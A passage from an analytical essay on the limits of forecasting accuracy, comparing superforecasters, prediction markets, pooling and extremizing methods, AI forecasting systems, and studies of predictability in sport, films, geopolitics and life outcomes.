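That conclusion is reasonable, but superforecasters also knew more. Their estimated information was 0.60, compared with 0.44 for trained teams and 0.32 for untrained people working alone. A separate test in the 2019 chapter supports this. Rounding forecasts to seven equally wide categories raised error by 0.5% for untrained people working alone, 3.3% for trained teams and 10.4% for superforecasters. If the fine distinctions in superforecasters' numbers had been mostly noise, rounding would have raised their error very little.

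The model may not fit the data well. Putting the published estimates into its formula gives expected scores of about 0.20 for trained teams and 0.13 for superforecasters, well above their actual scores of 0.14 and 0.08. The researchers also acknowledge that "noise" could include systematic effects that the model leaves out. But they did test the method in an experiment where people predicted how computer players would behave in a repeated game. When the experimenters added random errors, added one-sided errors or showed more rounds of play, the model identified the right change each time. The broad ranking of the three sources is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

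### How much noise is left to remove

Superforecasters had less than half as much noise as trained teams (0.28 versus 0.65). According to the model's formula, removing all the noise would improve trained teams' expected score by about 0.07 on the 0–1 scale, from 0.20 to 0.13, but superforecasters' score by only about 0.03, from 0.13 to 0.10. Training and better teamwork may keep reducing noise, but noise cannot fall below zero, so the gains must shrink as less of it remains.

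Superforecasters could still improve by removing the remaining noise from their forecasts, which wouldn't require learning anything new about the world. By this estimate, noise made up a little over a fifth of their expected error. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range for their noise of 0.15 to 0.47, but the whole range is above zero. Satopää and colleagues treat superforecasters' levels of bias, noise and information as approximately the best that humans can achieve on such questions. The noise estimate suggests that they were only the best so far, and that someone with the same evidence could do somewhat better.

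Superforecasters also underestimated the chance of change in about the last ten days before questions closed, and their bias became larger than that of ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to finish first. Someone who believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% improves their score by about 0.0025 on the 0–1 scale if the event doesn't happen, and worsens it by about 0.09 if it does. This makes their average score slightly worse, but a forecaster who wants to top the leader board may accept that risk. If that explains the bias, better incentives would correct it without more capable forecasters.

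These estimates describe individual members of the elite teams. Averaging several people's forecasts removes much of each person's noise, provided that they do not all make the same mistakes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows human teams to use simple tools, so the finding that individual superforecasters are noisy does not refute it. An AI whose only advantage over each team member was less noise might not outperform the team's average.

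To beat such an average by a wide margin, an AI would probably need more information, which in the model means extracting more from the available evidence. It is unclear how far that could go. The maximum of 1 requires knowledge of signals that do not exist yet, so nobody could reach it a month ahead. Satopää and colleagues calculate how much trained teams would gain from perfect forecasts, and attribute about 56% of that gain to noise and 27% to information. Because those figures assume complete knowledge of the future, they do not show what a real forecaster could achieve.

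The highest attainable level of information could be close to superforecasters' 0.60 or well above it. If it is 0.60, the model's formula gives a floor of about 0.10 on the 0–1 scale, which superforecasters could reach just by removing their remaining noise and a little bias. If careful reading of public sources could raise information to 0.80, the floor would fall to about 0.07, and most of the remaining improvement would have to come from evidence superforecasters had missed or underused.

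## Whether pooled forecasts and markets beat the best individuals

Combining superforecasters' forecasts with another source, such as a market price, can show whether they missed or underused evidence. If a forecast makes the best use of the available information, mixing in anything else drawn from that information cannot improve it on average. If the combination reliably scores better than the original forecast, the forecaster was below the ceiling.

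### Why a mixture can beat both of its parts

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two people each find a different clue. Each clue independently points the right way 75% of the time, so each person forecasts either 75% or 25%. If both clues point to "yes", each gives odds of 3 to 1. The odds multiply to 9 to 1, so someone who knew both clues would forecast 90%, which is more extreme than either person's forecast. If the clues conflict, they cancel out and the right forecast is 50%.

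| Forecast | Both clues say "yes" | Clues conflict | Expected Brier score, 0–1 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either person alone | 75% | 75% or 25% | 0.188 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 50% | 0.164 |
| Best use of both clues | 90% | 50% | 0.150 |

The average of the two people's forecasts beats either person's own forecast because it drops to 50% when their clues conflict. But it stays at 75% when the clues agree, since an average can't fall outside the range of the forecasts that go into it.

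The score of any such average follows an exact rule. If the second forecast gets weight w and the first gets the rest,

score of mixture = w × second score + (1 − w) × first score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Because of the last term, a mixture never scores worse than the weighted average of its parts' scores. It can still score worse than the better part. If one person says 90%, another says 50% and the event happens, the average of 70% scores 0.09, while the bolder forecast scores 0.01. The familiar finding that a crowd beats most of its members therefore doesn't show that it beats its best one.

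Giving a little weight to a weaker forecast improves a stronger one only if D, the average squared difference between the two forecasts, is larger than the gap between their Brier scores. If the stronger forecaster were at the ceiling, D and the gap would be equal on average, because any difference between the weaker forecast and the stronger one would be error in the weaker one. A D well above the gap is therefore a sign that the stronger forecaster could improve.

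### From an average to an extremized forecast

GJP's most successful method of pooling, which Mellers and colleagues describe in their 2019 chapter, discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had worked hard. It then averaged the forecasts as log odds and multiplied the result by a number a, which the team estimated from data:

log odds of pooled forecast = a × weighted average of individual log odds

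The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 90% means odds of 9. Suppose three people say 60%, 70% and 90%, and the third has the best record and gets half the weight. A plain average would be 73%. The weighted average of the log odds corresponds to odds of about 4.1, or 80%. Extremizing then raises these odds to the power a. With a = 2, the odds become about 17, and the pooled forecast rises to 94%. Mandel and Barnes used the same formula to correct the Canadian analysts' excessive caution.

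The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. For the two people with separate clues, a = 2 gives the right answer. If they had both found the same clue, a = 1 would be right. Using a = 2 would then turn a correct 75% into 90% and worsen the expected score from 0.188 to 0.21. Satopää and Ungar (2015) conclude that a weighted average needs extremizing because it doesn't combine the forecasters' information.

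Besides accounting for forecasters' separate information, extremizing helps correct for random errors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that these errors push an average towards 50%, because someone who should say 98% can err much further down than up. Taking the median avoids this problem. A pool that improves with extremizing may therefore contain people who all read the same news but whose estimates contain random errors.

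Extremizing can also push a forecast the wrong way. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean (2016)* explains that the adjustment should move a forecast away from the prior probability, which is not always 50%. Suppose that events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and two people with separate clues both say 40%. Each has found evidence that makes the event more likely, so the right combined forecast is 64%. GJP's formula with a = 2 would lower the 40% to 31%. This case is realistic, because changes from the status quo occurred on only about a fifth of the GJP questions that Satopää and colleagues studied.

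Mellers and colleagues report that GJP's method beat the plain average of a control group by as much as 60%. That figure reflects GJP's better forecasters, training and teams as well as its formula for combining forecasts. In the third-year comparison with intelligence analysts, the same kind of formula had over a third less error than a plain average of GJP's forecasts. Part of that improvement came from giving more weight to superforecasters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extremizing.

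### Polls against markets

A prediction market pools information through trading, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by moving it. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared markets with "prediction polls", in which people gave probabilities alone or in teams. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 GJP volunteers to one method or the other and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons.

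Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted forecasters by past performance and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

Traders in this experiment competed to rank highly on earnings, so the result may not carry over to markets with large sums at stake. Big markets have weaknesses too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

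### Whether elite teams gain less from extremizing

If elite teams gained less from extremizing than ordinary crowds did, that would suggest their members already shared most of what they knew. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the experiment with polls and markets left out the superforecasters, so it can't show whether elite teams gained less.

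The closest evidence concerns superforecasters who worked largely alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compare an AI system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024 for ForecastBench, a contest between AI systems and people. About eight superforecasters answered each question, and their median forecast scored 0.111 on the 0–1 scale. Extremizing the median improved its score, and a = 1.72 worked best. The researchers found that value after seeing the outcomes, but it is almost identical to the 1.73 that earlier theoretical work had proposed, so using 1.73 from the start would have worked about as well.

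Extremizing improved the superforecasters' accuracy only slightly. Even with the best value of a, they remained less accurate than the AI system, which scored 0.1076. If that comparison used the same 498 questions, extremizing lowered their error by at most 0.0034, or about 3%. It lowered the error of the AI system's averaged forecasts by about 6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. These figures compare superforecasters with an AI and include no elite teams, so they do not show whether pools of elite forecasters gain less from extremizing than pools of ordinary ones.

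A small gain from extremizing would also be ambiguous. Team members who share everything they know need no extremizing, but they may all have missed the same report. The gain could also be small because their forecasts were already close to 0% or 100%, or because some members were overconfident, which would offset the benefit. A small gain would be evidence that the team had pooled its own information well, but not that it had reached the ceiling, which depends on all the information the team could have found.

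Pooling more people does not make up for a lack of skill. On ForecastBench, the median forecast of about 49 members of the public scored 0.145, well behind the median forecast of eight superforecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a Metaculus contest, a pool of the ten best AI bots almost matched a team of professional forecasters, scoring −0.26 where zero means a tie. A pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research suggesting that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than how organisers question them or combine their answers.

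In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen score people by whether including them makes the crowd more accurate, rather than by their own past accuracy, and then weight those who help. Someone with a mediocre record can still score well by knowing something the others don't.

### Superforecasters against interest-rate markets

Most of the published comparisons between superforecasters and real-money markets concern central banks, and most come from Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' predictions. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, the company's largest comparison, covers 25 meetings of four central banks. Superforecasters' pooled forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.102, compared with 0.126 for the prediction market Polymarket. (The questions had three outcomes, and the scores are presumably on the 0–2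 scale.) The superforecasters were also ahead on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, but a single decision settles every forecast for a meeting, so the daily results are far from independent and the effective sample size is closer to 25.

Futures markets, where professional traders bet on interest rates, should be harder to beat. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises an article by Joel Suss of the *Financial Times*, who found that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures on US Federal Reserve decisions in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes another article by Suss, who says superforecasters beat the market in 2023, 2024 and the part of 2025 that had passed when he wrote. Before the Fed's last meeting of 2025, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) claimed that superforecasters would finish the year about twice as accurate as both futures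 and Polymarket if the Fed cut rates as expected.

Three good years are encouraging, especially since a newspaper, not the company, did some of the counting. But the Fed normally meets eight times a year, and many of its decisions are hardly in doubt by the time it meets. Fortune (2026) reported that, ahead of the January 2026 meeting, 99% of traders on the market Kalshi expected no change. The superforecasters' lead must therefore come mostly from earlier forecasts and a few contested meetings. Futures prices are also not pure forecasts, because they include what traders will pay to insure against a surprise.

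In July 2026 the *Financial Times* added an AI system to the comparison and tested it on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop it from using later information. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasons showed that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell where the market was wrong. An AI that mostly copies the price has a D close to zero, so it can add almost nothing to that price. The test therefore provides little evidence about what an AI that formed its own view would contribute.

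Good Judgment contrasts this with the September 2025 meeting, when its superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. They were right, but the extra confidence improved their score by less than 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. A forecaster who is always too confident would have gained just as much, so the record over many meetings is better evidence.

Superforecasters can also see market prices before they forecast. When they beat a market, they may be passing the combination test by adding their own judgment to the price, which would show that the market was below the human ceiling.

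### Beating a price that everyone can see

ForecastBench covers more subjects. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and other public forecasting platforms, and entrants see the crowd's price when they forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether each of 527 entrants had improved on the market by August 2026. 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few entrants with no real advantage would look good by luck.

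On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' median scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, on a 0–1 scale where lower is better. Without correction for multiple comparisons, a lead that large would arise by luck in about 2% of cases. Dominus considers the uncorrected figure fair for superforecasters, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems right, because the correction is meant for someone searching through 527 entrants for a winner. The result is moderate evidence, from a small set of questions, that superforecasters were more accurate than the market.

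Dominus says that nobody demonstrably beat the price they were shown, but entrants faced a harder test. Their forecasts were compared with the price ten days later, on the day forecasts were due. Across 3,175 questions, this newer price was more accurate, scoring 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one. An entrant could therefore have beaten the price they were shown but not the newer one.

Alur and colleagues compared the same superforecasters with market prices on 76 questions. The superforecasters scored 0.074 and the markets 0.096, a difference that would arise by luck about 7% of the time. Both analyses use the same human forecasts, so this one does not independently confirm the result. Good Judgment also objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, so their median is weak evidence of what its teams can do.

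### An AI that trails the market but improves it

The Bridgewater system gives the clearest result from a combination test. Ten AI agents search the news independently, and a supervising agent finds where they disagree and searches again to settle the differences. A formula then moves the resulting probability further from 50%. Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 busy prediction markets about politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025. They asked for forecasts at five dates in each market, for a total of 1,610 questions.

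| Forecast | Brier score, 0–1 scale |
| --- | --- |
| AI system | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| One-third AI, two-thirds market | 0.106 |

The AI was less accurate than the market, yet the mixture beat both. By the rule for mixtures, the three scores imply that D, the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, was about 0.04, so the forecasts typically differed by around 20 percentage points. The gap between their scores was only 0.015. If the market had already made the best use of all the information in the AI's forecasts, D would have been about 0.015 too.

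The researchers chose the weights using the other questions in the set, so they did not fit the mixture to the outcomes it had to predict. But the five questions from each market were closely related, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,610 separate questions would. A more serious worry is that searches about past events can turn up later news. The AI would then have information that traders could not have had, and that information would improve the mixture. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked such information. When they replaced the forecasts on heavily suspect ForecastBench questions with 50%, the AI's error rose by only 0.0007, much less than the mixture's gain of 0.005. They do not report the same check for the 322 markets.

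AI forecasts that used the market price also beat the price alone in other tests. On the ForecastBench market questions, the AI scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). *Forecasting Future Language (2026)* found that, in markets on whether particular words would come up in companies' earnings calls, an AI forecast combined with the market probability predicted better than the market alone.

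The improvement depends on the AI adding something the traders lack. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds (2026)* found that a plain average of several language models' forecasts had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), even after allowing for the market's constant updating. Averaging the forecasts removes some noise but cannot add news that none of the models had.

### The claim about elite teams

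These results are evidence against the idea that market prices are as accurate as forecasts can get. Individual superforecasters are also unlikely to be at the limit, since a simple formula improved even the median of several superforecasters' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about trained teams with simple tools, and such a team could use both the formula and the market price. To refute the claim, a new source would have to improve on that team's forecasts.

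None of the comparisons above tests that directly. The poll experiment left out superforecasters, the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked alone, and the Bridgewater system improved a market's forecasts. Good Judgment's figures come from pooled superforecasters, but they compare the pool with markets without combining the two. If its superforecasters do beat markets, the AI may be improving the market price with information those superforecasters already have.

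A direct test would record an elite team's pooled forecast, the market price and an independent AI forecast at the same moment, with the weights for combining them fixed in advance. The AI could improve the combined forecast even if it were less accurate than the team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team's Brier score is 0.08 and the AI's is 0.10 on the 0–1 scale, where lower is better, and that the mean squared difference between their forecasts (D) is 0.04. Giving the AI a quarter of the weight and the team the rest would lower the score to 0.0775, so the team could not have been at the ceiling.

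Such a small gain would be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are *near* the limit. Even the Bridgewater system's gain of 0.005 is only about 4% of the market's error, though a different source might add more.

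## Attempts to estimate where the limit lies

Combining forecasts can show that a forecaster has missed something, but not how much all forecasters are still missing. One way to estimate how much they are missing is to compare the accuracy of a sophisticated method with that of a crude one. If the sophisticated method is barely more accurate, there may be little room for improvement.

### What markets added to simple models

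Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, made this comparison for more than 7,000 professional American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. They grant that political questions are arguably more interesting, but sport and films provide far more events and have some of the busiest prediction markets.

For football, their crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance every time, which is how often home teams had won in the past. A slightly better model also used each team's last 16 games:

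chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share of wins − visitors' share of wins) ÷ 2

If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 4, the model gives the home team an 83% chance of winning. It leaves out injuries, the weather and everything else about the game. The simple model for films uses only the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before release.

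The table gives each method's root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Football, points margin | Football, chance of home win | Baseball, chance of home win | Films, log of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same forecast every time | 14.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The market's error was 3% lower than the simple model's for football margins and 6% lower for films. For baseball, the two errors were equal to two decimal places. An online contest in which football fans competed for cash prizes had an error within 1% of the market's. Goel and colleagues also tried to improve on the football market by correcting for any bias towards particular teams, but the error stayed at 13.3 points. They suggest there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

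Markets, fans and a short formula forecast football in very different ways, but their accuracy was similar, which is fairly good evidence of a limit for football. The fans could look up the betting odds, but the formula did not use them. All three methods could still have missed the same clues, such as details of players' fitness known only to the teams.

Because leagues keep football teams evenly matched, Goel and colleagues also separately examined games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of the total. The crude model did worse on these games, but the markets' errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points were only slightly smaller than the simple model's 13.5. In a blog post about the study, Goel (2010) conceded that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

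### Reeves's case for a small AI advantage

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applied its lesson to AI in July 2026. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. In a game between two top teams, for example, knowing which has home advantage helps a little, and further research helps even less. He therefore expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. In a footnote, he limits this to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different, so his claim is weaker than saying that humans are near the ceiling.

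The film results don't fit the comparison with the weather. Film revenue was highly predictable, since the simple model's squared error was about 87% lower than that of assuming every film earns the average. The market added little because the numbers of screens and searches already predicted most of the revenue. A small gain from a better method can therefore mean either that an outcome is mostly chance or that a few easily found facts are enough to predict most of it.

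Reeves also thinks that forecasting is a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view that humans are close to the limit in many areas. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. AI will never be better than people at Candy Land, but we can't infer from this what it can do elsewhere. He expects AI to eventually far outperform humans at most things, with forecasting as an exception.

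A plateau in forecasting would be weak evidence about other skills. A large AI lead in forecasting would matter more. It would make Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view less plausible, because they chose forecasting as one of their main examples.

### Alexander's three anchors

Scott Alexander replied in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. His main objection is that sport is designed to be uncertain, which he thinks explains why Metaculus's professionals beat a guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while sports markets beat it by only 0.04. He notes that even the most one-sided game might be 90–10, whereas a question such as whether the US will bomb Canada next month could be 99–1 or more.

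A guess of 50% is a very weak baseline, though, for questions about dramatic changes, because most such changes don't happen. If 20% of the questions resolve "yes", someone who knows nothing about politics but answers 20% every time scores 0.16, which is 0.09 better than guessing 50%. Much of the professionals' 0.13 improvement could come from knowing the base rate. The figure for sport also varies, since the baseball market beat the 50% guess by only about 0.01.

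Alexander then estimates how well AI might eventually forecast. He uses a scale on which answering 50% to everything scores −20, Metaculus's professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team he regards as the world's best, at 40 to 50. Since he can't measure the limit, he uses three "anchors", each of which assumes AI's future lead will be the same size as a gap that already exists.

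One anchor is 56, the score AI would get if it improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study. Another is 65, the score it would get if it beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professional superforecasters.

The remaining anchor comes from chess. Alexander rounds chess programs' 2.4-pawn advantage over top players to three pawns, which he puts at about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then treats the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals as equivalent to the champion-grandmaster gap, and gets a score of about 85.

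He doesn't show most of the arithmetic, but it can be roughly reconstructed by treating the scale as a straight line from −20 for a Brier score of 0.25 to 100 for a Brier score of zero. A forecaster at 50 who cut root mean squared error by 6% would then reach 56, and 65 is 50 plus Samotsvety's lead of 15. The chess figure is harder to reproduce. Adding three times that lead, or 45 points, would put Samotsvety at 95 or the professionals at 80.

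All three anchors therefore seem to depend on a score of 50 for Samotsvety. Alexander took that score from the team's own account of its record, which he calls something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. The table shows how much the difference between these scores matters, and how confident a calibrated forecaster would have to be, if equally confident in every answer, to reach each of Alexander's scores.

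| Source of the anchor | Alexander's score | Confidence needed | Score if Samotsvety is at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 90% | 47 |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 65 | 92% | 45 |
| Programs against people at chess | 85 | 97% | 55 |

That one change puts all three estimates below the lowest of Alexander's originals. On the same straight-line scale, the professionals' 35 corresponds to about 84% confidence. Whether AI could reach 85 depends on whether public evidence would justify averaging about 97% confidence on such questions. The chess comparison provides no evidence about this.

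### What a gain of 4 to 12 points would mean

Alexander converts his scores into percentage points of improvement over a prediction market. If the market stands at 50% and the event is going to happen, an AI scoring 56 would on average estimate 54%, one scoring 65 would estimate 56%, and one scoring 85 would estimate 62%. He concludes that the best possible AI would improve such markets by 4 to 12 percentage points. If Samotsvety scores 40, the same arithmetic gives an improvement of only about 2 to 5 points.

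These averages make the improvement look smaller than it is, because they include the times when the AI moves in the wrong direction. A calibrated AI that moved every such market to either 64% or 36% would average 54% on the events that happened, and its Brier score would be about 0.23 instead of 0.25. To average 62%, it would have to move the markets to about 75% or 25%, which would improve the score by about 0.06.

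Gains of 0.02 to 0.06 on uncertain questions would be hard to dismiss as trivial. They would be smaller on questions where the market probability is already 95%, because less error is left to remove.

The anchors are guesses about progress, not estimates of the ceiling. The market anchor applies a result from sport and films to geopolitics, although Alexander has just argued that sport is a special case. The Samotsvety anchor is based on the assumption that the next gain will be as large as the last. The chess anchor comes from a game without chance. A score of 100 isn't the ceiling either, because it requires knowing every outcome in advance. The highest attainable score could be anywhere between the best current forecasts and 100.

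Alexander acknowledges that some of his reference points are rough guesses and that he relied increasingly on AI for the calculations. He also argues that the limit must be at least slightly above current performance, because even the best forecaster has bad days, so the useful question is how far above. That is a better question than whether humans have reached the limit, although his numbers can't answer it.

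### Samotsvety's record

Samotsvety's *Team achievements* draws its figures mainly from the CSET-Foretell tournament, later renamed INFER, where lower relative scores are better. In 2020 Samotsvety scored −0.912 and the next team scored −0.062. In 2021 Samotsvety scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for a team of professional forecasters.

Samotsvety's relative score of −3.259 in 2021 must be a total over many questions rather than an average per question, because two Brier scores can differ by at most 2, even on the 0–2 scale. A large lead can therefore come from answering more questions as well as from being more accurate on each one. An earlier version of Samotsvety's own record gives different results for 2021, with the next team at −1.039 and the professionals at 0.064, and describes Samotsvety as a bit more than twice as good as its nearest rival. The later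 figures make it nearly four times as good.

The team also lists the Brier scores of 12 members on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. These are 18% to 37% lower than the median scores given for comparison. That is a strong record, but the comparison is with typical users of the site, not professionals. At least eight of the team's members are superforecasters, so its lead over "ordinary" superforecasters partly reflects differences in skill among superforecasters.

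Samotsvety won two seasons in a row, so it was probably better than the other teams. If so, the professionals it beat had not reached the limit. But Samotsvety is the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, made up of skilled humans using good tools, so its victories don't show that such teams could improve much.

### How accuracy falls with time

The limit should be lower for events further in the future, but few studies have measured by how much. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that vague wording can make old forecasts impossible to score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses forecasts that could be scored. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists to estimate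 probabilities 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 all these questions had answers.

One set of questions was about whether particular countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons. The other, asked only in 1997, was about border changes and successful secessions. The scores below are on the 0–1 scale. The "base rate" column shows the score a forecaster would have received by answering every question with the frequency at which such changes went on to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

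| Topic and horizon | Changes that happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

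Scores were worse for longer-range forecasts, partly because more changes had happened by the later dates, which made the questions harder for everyone. How fast accuracy falls also depends heavily on the subject. Compared with the base rate, the nuclear experts reduced error by about two-thirds at 10 years and by half at 25. On borders, experts and non-experts both reduced it by about a third at 10 years but only an eighth at 25.

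Only 47 people took part, of whom 15 counted as nuclear experts, and just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) accounted for all the changes in nuclear status. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to give probabilities in multiples of 10%, which is a crude scale for rare events. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance.

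Some of the long-range error was clearly avoidable. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that individual forecasts at that distance contained a lot of noise. People also tended to raise their estimates too slowly as the period grew longer. If the risk stays constant,

risk over n periods = 1 − (1 − risk over one period)ⁿ

If the risk stays constant, a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more gave later figures below what this formula implies. This could be reasonable if they expected the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear experts, who were more accurate, also stayed closest to the formula.

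Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend to 100 years by fitting a curve to the results. On this curve, forecasts about borders become no better than guessing 50% just after 50 years, while nuclear experts keep an advantage for a century. The extrapolation is very speculative. The curve eventually approaches a Brier score of 1, which means being certain and wrong every time, even though anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

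On GJP's much shorter questions, superforecasters were also less accurate in the first week than in the last. The forum post *How feasible is long range forecasting* says that an extrapolation from GJP's results is at least compatible with accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but that nobody can know. Such a decline doesn't show where the ceiling is at any horizon, because it reflects both growing uncertainty about the world and growing errors by the forecasters.

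### Limits in predicting social behaviour

Researchers can measure the limit exactly if they can run the same events many times. Martin and colleagues, whose best model explained 48% of the variation in how widely posts spread on Twitter, did this in a simulation. They built an artificial network of 7 million users and released posts into it, repeating each combination of user and post 1,000 times. Any differences between repeats had to be chance, so

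highest possible share explained = 1 − average variance between repeats ÷ total variance

When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could explain about 93% of the variation. When infectiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, the figure fell to 60%, probably because the most infectious posts had especially unpredictable results. Small errors in judging a post's appeal reduced the figure further. Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are not far from what their real model achieved.

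The simulation shows that events can be largely unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about how they begin. But its limits range from 60% to 93% depending on one assumption, so it can't show that 48% is close to the real limit. Martin and colleagues also note that a user's past success predicted almost as well as all the other data combined, and take this as a sign that most of the remaining variation is due to chance. As with the films, though, it may only mean that the other data mostly duplicated the information in past success.

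These limits apply to predictions made before anything has happened. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng et al., 2014) found that the further spread of photos on Facebook became more predictable as more people shared them. Geopolitical forecasters can revise their forecasts, so they too can often take early developments into account. Even if there were a low limit on how well anyone could predict a protest movement before it started, that limit would not necessarily apply to a forecast of its size made a month later.

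The best-known failure to predict individual lives occurred in the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams survey data on thousands of American families, covering each child's life from birth to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most accurate predictions of school grades explained just 19% of the variation, although the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child.

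Three of the other outcomes, such as whether the family would be evicted, were yes/no questions. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that the published accuracy figures for these were Brier scores compared with a baseline, which are hard to compare across outcomes when some are much rarer than others. Only about 6% of families were evicted, for example, so giving every family a 6% chance would already have scored about 0.056 on the 0–1 scale.

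The teams used many different methods, but they all learned from the same data, which included only 2,121 examples for predicting grades. That is very few for learning how thousands of facts about a child interact, so the teams' similar results may reflect a shortage of data as well as the unpredictability of children's lives.

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. One girl's father died unexpectedly after the last survey the teams could use, and her schoolwork suffered. Another child had a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, apparently because he spent one term studying in the basement, where he played video games. A third did better than expected, with help from relatives and an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school. The surveys hadn't covered that kind of support.

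Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as irreducible error because they define the term relative to the information in the surveys. But someone who had talked to the family could have known about the neighbour, and someone forecasting a month ahead could have known about the basement. Only the father's death looks impossible to foresee. Geopolitical forecasters can look for new information and usually predict months ahead instead of six years, so much of the error that was irreducible for the 160 teams would be avoidable for them.

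### Comparing the fields

The results can be compared by calculating what fraction of a naive guess's squared error the best forecasts removed. The figures are approximate because some of the published scores are heavily rounded.

| Outcome | Best forecasts | Naive guess | Error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball games | Betting market | Home team's usual chance | 4% |
| Football games | Betting market | Home team's usual chance | 12% |
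| Border changes within 25 years | Experts and non-experts alike | Base rate | 12% |
| School grades at 15 | Best entry in the challenge | Average grade | 19% |
| Spread of Twitter posts | Best model | Average spread | 48% |
| New nuclear powers within 25 years | Nuclear experts | Base rate | 50% |
| Mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus | Professional forecasters | 50% every time | 52% |
| Opening revenue of films | Prediction market | Average film | 88% |

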